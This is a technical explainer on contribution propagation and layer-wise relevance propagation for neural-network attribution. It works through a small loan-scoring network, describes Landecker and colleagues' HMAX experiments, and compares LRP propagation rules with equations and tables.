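# Contribution propagation: explaining a neural network's decision by tracing its output back to the inputs

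## What a contribution is and which question it answers

Contribution propagation explains one decision of a trained neural network. It starts with the network's output and divides that number among the units that fed directly into it. It then divides each unit's share among the units one layer further back, and repeats this until every input has a share, called its contribution. Positive contributions raised the output and negative ones lowered it.

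"Contribution propagation" can mean a particular algorithm or the wider family of methods of which it is an early member. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues coined the name in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (2013) for an algorithm they tested on image recognition. Other researchers have since worked backward from the output in the same way, but with different rules for dividing the shares. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) credits the approach to both Landecker's group and Sebastian Bach and colleagues, who introduced it for convolutional networks. A tutorial, *Robust Explainability* (2021), groups Bach's method, layer-wise relevance propagation, with the later DeepLIFT under the heading "attribution propagation".

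Landecker and colleagues had two uses in mind for contribution propagation. The first was showing the evidence for a classification in medical diagnosis or financial decisions, where each classification carries a high risk and someone may have to justify it. The second was checking networks that score well in tests, since a network can get the right answers from accidental patterns in its data.

All these procedures are attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for its part in one output. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this narrow task from explanation in general, which also includes rules, comparisons with similar cases, and counterfactuals (accounts of what would have had to be different for the output to change).

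### A loan network small enough to work by hand

A layered network is a chain of simple calculations. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Units between the input and the output are hidden units. Training sets the weights and biases, and from then on the network is just a long formula, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write as

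$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Here each $W$ holds the weights of one layer, each $b$ its biases, and $\phi$ is the fixed function.

Suppose a lender uses a very small network of this kind. Its inputs are an applicant's debt $x_1$, missed payments $x_2$ and length of credit history $x_3$, all in simple units. It has two hidden units and one output, a risk score:

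$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 - x_3)$$

$$s = 2h_1 + h_2 - 3$$

The lender declines when $s$ is 0 or more. An applicant with two units of debt, one missed payment and one unit of history is written (2, 1, 1). For this applicant, the first hidden unit gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1. The score is 2·2 + 1 − 3 = 2, so the lender declines. Computing the output from the inputs in this way is called a forward pass.

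The three equations show how the network behaves in general. More debt or more missed payments never lower the score, and a longer history never raises it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call this kind of description a global explanation, whereas a local explanation concerns an individual prediction. The global description is correct, but it does not explain why a particular applicant was refused. A second applicant has no debt, three missed payments and one unit of history. The hidden units give 2 and 5, the score is 6, and the lender declines. Debt raises the risk score in this network, but it cannot be a reason for turning down someone who has none. Landecker and colleagues made the same objection to rule extraction, a family of methods that derive general rules from a network's weights. They argued that the rules describe the model's behaviour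 over a large set of data but do not show what caused any one classification.

### Which number to explain

A contribution is a share of a single real number, usually called the score, so the analyst first has to choose which score to explain. For a classifier that only reports "positive" or "negative" according to the sign of a function $f$, Landecker and colleagues explain the value of $f$, which they treat as an estimate of the classifier's confidence. A network that chooses among many classes has one output per class, and the analyst picks one, usually the output for the correct class. The loan network has only one score, $s$.

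Many networks have one more step, which turns the score into a probability. If the lender used the common sigmoid function for this, a score of 0 would become 0.5 and a score of 2 would become 0.88. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the paper that set out DeepLIFT, uses a toy case to give a reason for explaining the score instead of the probability, even though people find the probability easier to read. The case adds two inputs, passes the sum through a sigmoid, and compares the result with the probability of 0.5 produced when both inputs are zero. With inputs of 50 and 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and the inputs contribute 0.5 and 0. With inputs of 100 and 100, the probability is still almost exactly 1, so each input contributes 0.25, and the first input's contribution has halved even though its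 value has doubled.

The same flattening would affect the loan network. A small change in the score moves the probability by about a tenth of that change at a score of 2, but only about a four-hundredth at a score of 6. The reasons against the second applicant would therefore seem weaker, even though the network rates that applicant as a much worse risk.

Where several classes compete, the matter is less settled. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a study of heatmaps for image classifiers, notes that most methods explain the value before the softmax, the function that turns a set of class scores into probabilities. Its objection is that such heatmaps can also light up regions belonging to other classes. For one popular method, Grad-CAM, it derives the relation between the two kinds of heatmap:

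$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k (E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}})$$

The heatmap for the probability of class $c$ is a weighted sum of comparisons between that class and each of its rivals. The probability is therefore the right target for finding out why this class came out ahead of the others, and the raw score for finding out what raised this class's score. The loan network has no rival classes, so $s$ is the natural choice. When attribution methods are compared, they must all explain the same target. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), for instance, applies several methods to a small neural network and gives them all the value before the sigmoid as their target.

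### Sensitivity and contribution

The most obvious tool for explaining $s$ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly. A backward pass computes it, starting from the output. A small rise in $h_1$ raises $s$ by twice as much, and a small rise in $h_2$ raises $s$ by the same amount. Both hidden units are above zero for the applicant (2, 1, 1), so the ReLUs pass small changes through unaltered. Debt feeds only $h_1$, with weight 1, so its gradient is 2·1 = 2. Missed payments feed $h_1$ with weight 1 and $h_2$ with weight 2, so their gradient is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. Credit history feeds only $h_2$, with weight −1, so its gradient is 1·(−1) = −1. The gradients are (2, 4, −1). Raising missed payments from 1 to 1.1 raises the score from 2 to 2.4, which matches their gradient of 4.

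From these numbers the applicant can learn that a bit more debt would do half the damage of an equal rise in missed payments. They do not show how much of the score the existing debt accounts for. Landecker and colleagues separate the two things with an example that needs no network at all. Take $f = 2a + 2b$ and two different inputs:

| Input (a, b) | Output f | Gradients | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
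| (3, −1) | 4 | (2, 2) | (6, −2) |
| (−1, 3) | 4 | (2, 2) | (−2, 6) |

Both rows have the same output and the same gradients. But in the first row the output is positive because of $a$ and despite $b$, while in the second the roles are reversed, and this difference appears only in the last column.

Sensitivity and contribution can rank the inputs in opposite orders. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar would add more to the total in the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000.

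Montavon and colleagues say that sensitivity answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?" They also show that a common version of sensitivity, which squares each component of the gradient, gives values that add up to the squared length of the gradient. For the loan applicant that sum is 4 + 16 + 1 = 21, which has no useful relation to the score of 2.

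Sensitivity is still useful to know. Gradients can help an applicant who wants to lower the score, but they hold only for small changes. If the credit history grew from 1 to 4, extrapolating from a gradient of −1 would give a fall of 3. The score actually falls by 1, because $h_2$ reaches zero when the history reaches 2 and stays there.

### Additive models, and what hidden units do to them

The contributions in the table were easy to find because $f$ is a sum with one term for each input. A classifier is additive when its score has the form

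$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n) + b$$

In 2006, Brett Poulin and colleagues proposed defining the contribution of feature $i$ in such classifiers as $f_i(x_i)$, the amount it adds to the sum. Landecker and colleagues start from this definition. Each term must depend on only one feature, but it need not be linear. In the generalized additive models that Mumuni and Mumuni describe, each feature has its own curve, so one can plot the curves separately and read off what each feature adds.

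The definition of a contribution is largely settled for linear models. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls it canonical to define each feature's contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its value in a comparison input. Consistent with this, Ancona and colleagues prove that five attribution methods, including simplified forms of layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, give the same numbers on a linear model. Linear models are also the only ones where, for every group of features, the contributions add up to the change in output when one removes the group.

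This no longer works when a network has hidden units. In the loan network, $h_1$ mixes debt with missed payments, and the cut at zero makes the effect of one depend on the other. An applicant with zeros everywhere scores −3. Suppose we fill in the real values one at a time. Adding the debt first raises the score to −1, and adding the missed payment then raises it to 3, so the debt gets 2 points and the missed payment gets 4. If we add the missed payment before the debt, the score again rises to −1 and then to 3, but now the missed payment gets 2 points and the debt gets 4. (Credit history, added last, takes off 1 point in both cases.) The first of the two inputs gets fewer points because it has to offset the bias of −1 inside $h_1$. Neither order is more correct, so we could credit the debt with either 2 or 4 points.

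One might hope to escape by looking only at the neighbourhood of the applicant. As long as both hidden units stay above zero, the network is equal to

$$s = 2x_1 + 4x_2 - x_3 - 5$$

This formula looks additive, and its weights are the gradients from before, but it is valid only in that neighbourhood. For the applicant with zeros everywhere, it gives −5, while the true score is −3. The constant term, −5, also belongs to no input. Someone still has to decide whether to report it separately, spread it over the inputs, or remove it by comparing the applicant being explained with another one.

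Wang and colleagues point out that dividing a prediction among its inputs has infinitely many solutions, because there is one prediction and as many unknown contributions as inputs. A natural requirement is conservation, which means that the contributions must add up to the quantity being explained, and any share assigned to the biases must be stated. Conservation is a good test for catching errors, but it rules out few solutions. If the biases get no share, (2, 0, 0) and (40, −39, 1) both add up to the applicant's score. Researchers therefore impose further requirements, for example that a feature the model ignores should get zero. Wang and colleagues warn that even a full list of such axioms may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation. In practice, the contributions depend heavily on the rule chosen for dividing shares, and two reasonable rules can give the same applicant different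 contributions.

### What the network's inner values make possible

One can explain a decision without looking inside the network by changing the inputs, running the network again and comparing the outputs. The simplest version, occlusion, sets one input at a time to zero. For the applicant (2, 1, 1), removing the debt lowers the score by 4, removing the missed payment lowers it by 3, and removing the credit history raises it by 1. This takes four runs, counting the original. But removing the debt and the missed payment together lowers the score by 5, while their separate effects add up to 7. Catching every joint effect would require trying every combination of inputs, which takes 8 runs for three inputs and more than a billion for thirty. Methods of this kind therefore rely on sampling, and Landecker and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on the sample.

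Even occluding one input at a time is slow when the inputs are pixels. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that occlusion takes up to several hours per image, while propagation needs a single backward sweep regardless of the number of pixels.

Propagation breaks one large problem into smaller ones. The loan network's score of 2 is the sum of 4 from $h_1$, 1 from $h_2$ and −3 from the bias. The inputs mix one layer further back, where the analyst has two small problems: how to divide the share of $h_1$ between debt and missed payments, and how to divide the share of $h_2$ between missed payments and history. Landecker and colleagues make the same point about much bigger networks. These networks are too complicated to interpret whole, but the calculation at any single node is simple. Propagation also takes little computation because it reuses values from the forward pass. One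 forward pass and one backward pass are normally enough. Ancona and colleagues note that some methods need several, but that the number does not grow with the number of inputs.

Propagation is fast but has two drawbacks. Occlusion measures a change in the output, whereas Ancona and colleagues concede that the results of backward methods can hardly be tied directly to any such change. Propagation also needs the network's weights, so a lender that rents its risk scores from another company and sees only the scores cannot use it and has to go back to trial runs.

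For a lender that does have the weights, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose the score. For the declined applicant this is $s = 2$, or else the difference between that score and the score of a reference case, such as an approved applicant.
2. Choose the rule by which each unit passes its share back. This should happen before anyone sees the results, since a lender that tries several rules and keeps the most convenient answer is in effect picking its own reasons.
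3. Run the forward pass, keep the hidden values, and propagate the shares back to debt, missed payments and credit history.
4. Test the result. The contributions should change if random weights replace the trained ones, and the score should fall when the inputs with large positive contributions are taken away.
5. Report the reasons in words the applicant can use, which in the United States is also a legal duty.

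## The 2013 contribution-propagation algorithm

Will Landecker, Michael Thomure, Luís Bettencourt, Melanie Mitchell, Garrett Kenyon and Steven Brumby devised the algorithm at Portland State University, the Santa Fe Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory. They applied it to a family of image-recognition networks called HMAX, whose layers alternate between two kinds of node. A pattern-matching node computes how closely its inputs resemble a stored pattern, called its kernel. A maximum node passes on the largest of its inputs.

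Landecker and colleagues' network has four such layers. The first compares small patches of the image with edges at eight angles. In the second, maximum nodes keep the strongest edge response in each neighbourhood. The third compares groups of these responses with more complex kernels, such as a corner, and the fourth keeps only the best match for each complex kernel anywhere in the image. This produces a list of numbers, one per complex kernel, which a linear classifier turns into a score.

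### Passing contributions down

The algorithm rests on the idea that a node matters to the classification if it matters to the nodes it feeds and those nodes matter to the classification. As a formula, this is

$$C_i = \sum_{j} q_{ij}\, C_j$$

Here $C_i$ is the contribution of node $i$, the sum runs over every node $j$ that $i$ feeds, and $q_{ij}$ is the share of $i$ in $j$. Landecker and colleagues require every share to lie between 0 and 1, and the shares in each node to add up to 1, so $q_{ij}$ is the fraction of $j$'s value that comes from $i$.

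These conditions guarantee conservation below the classifier. Each node passes on its whole contribution, so every layer has the same total as the layer above it. Carrying the calculation down to the pixels requires only a rule for the classifier and a rule for each kind of node.

### The classifier, the maximum and the pattern match

The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total. The contribution of a feature is its product:

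$$C_i = x_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{v} \alpha_v v_i$$

The second formula expresses the weight in terms of the support vectors. Training selects these examples $v$ and gives each a coefficient $\alpha_v$. A contribution at this level can be negative.

On the loan network, this step would leave the bias of −3 unassigned, since it belongs to neither hidden unit. Landecker and colleagues avoided this problem by training their classifier without a bias. They did so only to make the pictures simpler, and it did not hurt accuracy in their experiment with photographs, which was 94% without a bias and 93% with one.

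For a maximum node, the largest input gets a share of 1 and the others get 0. If $r$ inputs tie for the largest, each gets $1/r$. Landecker and colleagues justify this rule by treating the node as a switch that lets one input through. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which applies layer-wise relevance propagation to text, also uses it. However, the shares don't reflect how close the inputs are. If the inputs are 0.90 and 0.89, the first gets a share of 1, although the node's value would only fall to 0.89 without it.

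A pattern-matching node with kernel $p$ computes

$$\exp\left(-\beta \sum_i (x_i - p_i)^2\right)$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the inputs move away from the kernel. The constant $\beta$ sets how fast it falls. An input should get a larger share the closer it is to its own target $p_i$, so Landecker and colleagues apply the same exponential to each input separately and divide by the total:

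$$q_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\beta (x_i - p_i)^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\beta (x_k - p_k)^2)}$$

For example, a node with $\beta = 1$ has two inputs, one at a squared distance of 0 from its target and the other at a squared distance of 1. The exponentials are 1 and 0.368, which add up to 1.368, so the shares are 0.731 and 0.269. If the node's own contribution is 2, it passes down 1.46 and 0.54. If the second input also has a share of 0.6 in another node whose contribution is −1, it receives −0.6 from that node, and its total is 0.54 − 0.6 = −0.06.

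The rule is a reasonable guess, but it does not follow from the node's formula. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the node multiplies one factor per input, but the rule divides the credit as if the node added those factors. The shares also depend only on the differences between the squared distances. Squared distances of 5 and 6 give shares of 0.731 and 0.269 again, although neither input is near its target.

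In the actual network, the shares were much more even than in this example. Each complex kernel covers 7 by 7 positions and 8 edge angles, or 392 inputs. The researchers scaled the inputs and the kernel to length 1, and none of the numbers is negative, so the 392 squared distances can add up to at most 2, an average of about 0.005. With their setting of $\beta = 5$, an input at that distance has an exponential of 0.97, against 1 for a perfect match. Most inputs therefore get almost the same share whether they matched or not, and the algorithm locates the evidence mainly through the maximum nodes.

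### Inputs that pull against each other

The classifier's rule allows negative contributions, but the shares below the classifier are never negative. A node with a positive contribution can therefore pass only positive amounts or zero to its inputs, even to an input that lowered its output. In the worked example, the node's output is 0.368 and would have been 1 if the second input had also been on target, so the whole shortfall is due to that input. The second input still receives 0.54, which has the same sign as the amount passed to the input that matched.

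On the loan network, this would produce a wrong reason. The 2013 paper has no rule for hidden units that add up weighted inputs, but any such rule would have to meet its conditions on shares. For the applicant (2, 1, 1), missed payments add 2 to the second hidden unit, and credit history, which feeds no other unit, subtracts 1. Because shares must lie between 0 and 1, the method could give credit history a share of zero or count it as a reason for the refusal, but could not show that it helped the applicant.

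Landecker's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision* (2014), lifted the restriction for nodes that add up one term per input. It defined each input's share as that input's term divided by the node's total, so missed payments would have a share of 2 in that hidden unit and credit history a share of −1. Layer-wise relevance propagation also uses signed shares. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, calls that method an extension of contribution propagation.

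Landecker proves that the revised method is correct for linear networks. A linear network with any number of layers is equivalent to a single weighted sum, and propagating through the layers gives the same contributions as reading them off that sum. The method is therefore hardly necessary for these networks. Landecker could not state a similar theorem for networks whose nodes add up nonlinear terms, and concedes that the guarantees do not cover the pattern-matching rule, so the case for using the method on HMAX has to come from experiments.

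### A test with a known answer

Landecker and colleagues first needed a task where they knew which features the network detected. They trained it to tell an L from an inverted L, using ten images of each. Each image showed the shape in a random place, tilted by up to five degrees, on a noisy background. The network had only two complex kernels, which they made by recording the lower layers' response to the corner of each shape, a technique called imprinting.

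Each test image had nine shapes in a three-by-three grid, including one L and one inverted L. Neither answer was correct, and all the scores were very close to the boundary between the classes. In the published map of pixel contributions, the area around the L counts toward "L" and the area around the inverted L counts against it. Landecker later got a similar result with upright and inverted V shapes, on a network that used weighted sums instead of pattern matching.

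The experiment would have exposed a gross error, such as credit landing on one of the seven irrelevant shapes, but it is an easy test. The top maximum nodes select one location for each of the two kernels, so following the maxima leads to the right corners almost regardless of how the pattern-matching rule divides the shares below. The even balance between the two shapes is not evidence for the method either, because conservation forces the contributions to add up to a score near zero. Landecker and colleagues also judged the maps by eye, without an error rate or a comparison with another method.

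### Chairs, dalmatians and what stood behind them

The next experiment used photographs from Caltech101, a common computer-vision benchmark. The network had to distinguish chairs (the positive class) from dalmatians (the negative class), with 60 images of each. Landecker and colleagues randomly split the images ten times, each time using 30 per class for training and 30 for testing. They imprinted 1,000 complex kernels from random patches of the training images. The network classified an average of 94% of the test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 3%.

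For some photographs, the contributions fell mostly on the dog or the chair, as hoped. For others, which the network also classified correctly, much of the contribution came from the background. In one dalmatian picture, the background looked rather like a dalmatian, which makes the result less surprising. In one chair picture, Landecker and colleagues could not say why the background counted toward "chair". They note that it may have counted as evidence against a dalmatian, since with only two classes, evidence for a chair and evidence against a dalmatian have the same sign.

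They looked through the maps for 60 classifications of test images and found 5 that seemed to be correct mainly because of the background. They judged this by subjective inspection and left a proper definition of such cases to later work.

This finding was useful because a developer who suspects that some of the right answers depend on the scenery can collect more varied photographs before relying on the system. Since their training set was the size that other researchers used with Caltech101, Landecker and colleagues also asked more broadly whether high scores on that dataset reflected an ability to recognise objects or only to pick up background cues.

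The maps are weaker as evidence that the algorithm is correct. When credit lands on the background, either the network used the background or the algorithm misplaced the credit, and the map doesn't show which. Misplacement is plausible here because a complex kernel responds to a region up to about 43 pixels wide in a 256-by-256 image, and the pattern-matching rule spreads credit almost evenly over the kernel's inputs. If the region straddles the edge of a chair, some of the credit for the chair will fall on the wall behind it. This could explain credit close to an object better than credit far from it. Replacing the backgrounds and running the network again would have been a more direct check, but the paper reports no such trial.

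Even a perfectly accurate map would not identify the cue. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that such maps show where the important features are but not what the network recognised there. A patch of background might matter because of its texture, its sharpness or a single edge.

Landecker and colleagues tested one picture edited to contain both a chair and a dalmatian. The network classified it as a dalmatian. The map showed some evidence for "chair" on the side where the chair stood and stronger evidence for "dalmatian" on the dog. Conservation again explains why the dalmatian evidence was stronger overall, because a negative score must have more negative than positive contributions. The placement of the evidence is more informative, and it was sensible in this one picture.

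### The blurred backgrounds

In the dissertation, Landecker next used a collection of 1,200 photographs, half of which contained an animal. HMAX owed some of its reputation to its accuracy on this collection, which was comparable to that of people who saw each picture only for a moment. Other researchers had taken this as a sign that HMAX works like the primate visual cortex. Landecker's version of HMAX classified about 78% of the test images correctly. The contributions sometimes came from the animal and sometimes mainly from the background.

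Landecker then looked more closely at the photographs and noticed that many of the animal pictures had blurry backgrounds, while the pictures without animals tended to be sharp all over. Professional photographers had taken them, and focusing on an animal often blurs the background. If the network was relying on blur, its human-like accuracy would be weak evidence that it sees as humans do.

Melanie Mitchell, who supervised the dissertation, later told what appears to be the same story in the book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. According to a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, a graduate student realised that the network was putting pictures with blurry backgrounds in the animal category instead of recognising animals. The dissertation supports a weaker claim. The maps pointed to the background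 in some of the pictures, and Landecker attributed this to blur after looking at the photographs, but did not test that explanation, for example by blurring the backgrounds of pictures without animals.

The bias in such photographs is real, though. Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013), in *Animal Detection in Natural Images*, describe the same pattern in the Corel stock photographs, which most research on animal detection had used. The animals are sharp against mostly blurry backgrounds, while the landscapes are in focus throughout. For comparison they used a newer collection, in which pictures with and without an animal can be cut from the same scene. People still spotted the animals very quickly, so they can manage without the blur. It is unknown whether Landecker's network could too, because it was never given such pairs to classify.

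## Dividing the output score among the inputs: layer-wise relevance propagation

The 2013 algorithm had no rule for the usual units of a neural network, which add up weighted inputs, and its shares could not be negative. Bach, Binder and colleagues removed both limits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They call a contribution "relevance", so the method is called layer-wise relevance propagation, usually shortened to LRP.

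Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints rather than a single formula. The main constraint is conservation, which must hold at every unit and therefore in every layer. Conservation alone still allows useless answers. For example, dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term would give every input the same sign as the score, so no input could count against the decision. Bach and colleagues therefore took their rule for dividing the score from the forward pass.

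### The basic rule

Let $a_i$ be the value of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$, and $b_j$ the bias of unit $j$. On the forward pass, unit $j$ computes the total

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

and passes it through the ReLU. Unit $i$ supplied $a_i w_{ij}$ of this total, so it gets that fraction of $j$'s contribution:

$$C_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, C_j$$

Landecker's dissertation had used the same signed share a year earlier.

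For the declined applicant (2, 1, 1), the score of 2 is the sum of 4 from $h_1$, 1 from $h_2$ and −3 from the bias, so these are their contributions. One layer back, the total of $h_1$ is 2, the sum of 2 from debt, 1 from missed payments and −1 from its bias. Its contribution of 4 is twice its total, so each term is doubled, giving 4 to debt, 2 to missed payments and −2 to the bias. The total of $h_2$ is 1, the sum of 2 from missed payments and −1 from credit history. Its contribution is also 1, so its terms stay the same.

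Adding up the relevance each input received gives (4, 4, −1). These sum to 7, and the two biases absorbed −5, so the total equals the score of 2. The basic rule shows that the applicant's credit history lowered the risk score, which the 2013 algorithm could not show.

The inputs get more than the score because the biases are negative. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs of unit $j$ together receive $C_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, which for $h_1$ is 4 · 1.5 = 6. The inputs get credit for offsetting the negative bias as well as for what remains afterwards.

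Bach and colleagues add that the biases' share can be redistributed to the inputs if necessary. One way to do this is to leave $b_j$ out of $z_j$ in the formula. The contributions then become (1.07, 1.33, −0.40), which add up to 2 with nothing left for the biases. Missed payments, which had tied with debt, are now the main reason for the refusal. A lender that reports such numbers should therefore say how it treated the biases.

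### The basic rule is gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives every input its value multiplied by its gradient. Ancona and colleagues derive this from a more general result, but a direct proof is short. It works backward from the output and shows that every unit satisfies

$$C_i = a_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i}$$

At the output, the value is $s$ and its gradient with respect to itself is 1, so the formula gives $s$, as it should. Now suppose the formula holds for every unit $j$ in some layer. Putting it into the basic rule gives, for a unit $i$ one layer further back,

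$$C_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

The ratio $a_j/z_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active, because the ReLU left its total unchanged, and 0 if the total was negative, because the ReLU turned it into zero. The output unit has no ReLU, so its ratio is always 1. The ratio therefore equals the slope of the ReLU wherever there is one, and by the chain rule the sum equals $\partial s/\partial a_i$. This shows that the formula holds one layer back, and repeating the step extends it to the inputs.

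Multiplying the applicant's gradients (2, 4, −1) by the inputs (2, 1, 1) gives (4, 4, −1) again. The −5 assigned to the biases is the constant in the formula $s = 2x_1 + 4x_2 - x_3 - 5$, which describes the network near this applicant.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* states the equality only for networks without biases. The proof also works with biases, as long as $z_j$ includes them. If the bias is missing from the denominator, the ratio for an active unit is no longer 1 and the equality fails, which is why the version without a share for the biases gave different numbers.

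Because of this equality, the basic rule gives a lender the same information as multiplying the gradients by the inputs. The equality also means that an input of zero always gets a contribution of zero. An applicant with four units of debt, no missed payments and one unit of history has a score of 3, and the lender declines the application. The clean payment record gets a contribution of 0, although it kept the score from being higher. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes this as an implicit zero reference, because the method in effect compares each input with zero. Zero is the best possible value for missed payments but the worst for credit history.

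In deep networks, the gradient can also change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering, which makes contributions that follow the gradient noisy. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore uses the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image classifier. The other rules deal with the noise by departing from the gradient.

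### The epsilon, alpha-beta, positive-only and gamma rules

The epsilon rule adds a small positive constant $\epsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$C_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, C_j$$

Bach and colleagues introduced the epsilon rule because the basic rule divides by $z_j$, so the shares can become enormous when $z_j$ is close to zero. Ancona and colleagues note that ReLU units do not have this problem, since the ratio $a_j/z_j$ never exceeds 1. But a sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when $z_j$ is 0.01, which makes the ratio about 50. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments with sigmoid units, even the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful results, and the contributions were concentrated on a few inputs.

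In a ReLU network, adding $\epsilon$ means that an active unit passes on only $z_j/(z_j + \epsilon)$ of the relevance it would under the basic rule. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, that is 95% for $h_1$, whose total is 2, and 91% for $h_2$, whose total is 1. Units that barely fired, or whose inputs nearly cancelled out, lose most of their influence, which removes some of the noise.

Some propagation rules do not conserve the total relevance exactly. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) sorts the rules by how well they preserve it. The gamma rule meets the paper's main condition, while the epsilon rule fails even a weaker one, which requires every unit in a layer to lose the same fraction of its relevance.

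The alpha-beta rule treats the terms that raised a unit's total separately from those that lowered it:

$$C_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{z_j^-} \right) C_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The superscripts mark the positive and negative terms, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums, each including the bias if it has that sign. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta$ has the opposite sign.) Neither sum mixes signs, so terms cannot cancel and leave a tiny denominator. The analyst can also choose how much weight to give negative evidence. According to Montavon and colleagues, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier, while $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

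However, $\beta$ fixes the total amount of negative evidence in each unit, whether the negative terms are large or small. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, credit history gets −0.80, close to the −1 of the basic rule. If the weight on credit history were −0.01 instead of −1, the network would hardly use it, and the basic rule would give it −0.01. But credit history would still be the only negative term in $h_2$ and get all of that unit's negative share, so the alpha-beta rule would give it −1.99, making a nearly irrelevant input look like the applicant's best point. A unit with no negative terms needs a special case, because the fraction is then 0/0.

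Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule, also known as the $z^+$ rule:

$$C_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{z_j^+}\, C_j$$

For the declined applicant, the positive terms at the output are 4 and 1, so $h_1$ gets four fifths of the score of 2, or 1.6, and $h_2$ gets 0.4. Debt supplied two thirds of the positive terms in $h_1$ and gets 1.07. Missed payments get the other third, 0.53, and all of the 0.4 from $h_2$, for a total of 0.93. Credit history gets 0. The contributions (1.07, 0.93, 0) add up to 2, with no share for the biases.

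These numbers pass the conservation test, but they don't show the protective effect of the applicant's credit history. An applicant who saw them might conclude that a longer history would make no difference, when one more unit would lower the score by 1. The 2013 algorithm had the same defect.

The gamma rule is a compromise. It increases the positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ and leaves the negative ones as they are:

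$$C_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+) + b_j + \gamma b_j^+}\, C_j$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, the negative terms matter less, and the results approach those of the positive-only rule. The table shows the applicant's contributions under each rule.

| Rule | Debt | Missed payments | Credit history | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
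| Basic | 4 | 4 | −1 | −5 |
| Basic, no share for biases | 1.07 | 1.33 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 3.63 | 3.55 | −0.87 | −4.67 (0.36 lost) |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4.27 | 3.73 | −0.80 | −5.20 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.68 | −0.51 | −2.97 |
| Positive-only | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

The sizes are hard to compare across rows because the rules give the biases very different amounts. The order of the reasons also depends on the rule. Debt and missed payments tie under the basic rule, missed payments come first when the biases get no share, and debt comes first under all the other rules. If the lender had to give the applicant a single main reason, that reason would depend on the choice of rule.

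### Different rules for different layers

Practitioners usually mix the rules. Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output of an image classifier, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. For the convolutional layers below, which apply the same small filters across the image, they recommend the gamma or alpha-beta rule, because in a deep stack of such layers it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt. These rules favour positive terms, which spreads the credit over a group of pixels.

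The input layer often gets a separate rule because the rules above never assign a contribution to a black pixel, whose value is zero. The $w^2$ rule ignores the input values and divides each share in proportion to the squared weights. The $z^B$ rule uses the known range of pixel values, measuring each pixel from the bottom of the range if its weight is positive and from the top if its weight is negative. The flat rule divides each share equally, which gives a coarser but smoother picture.

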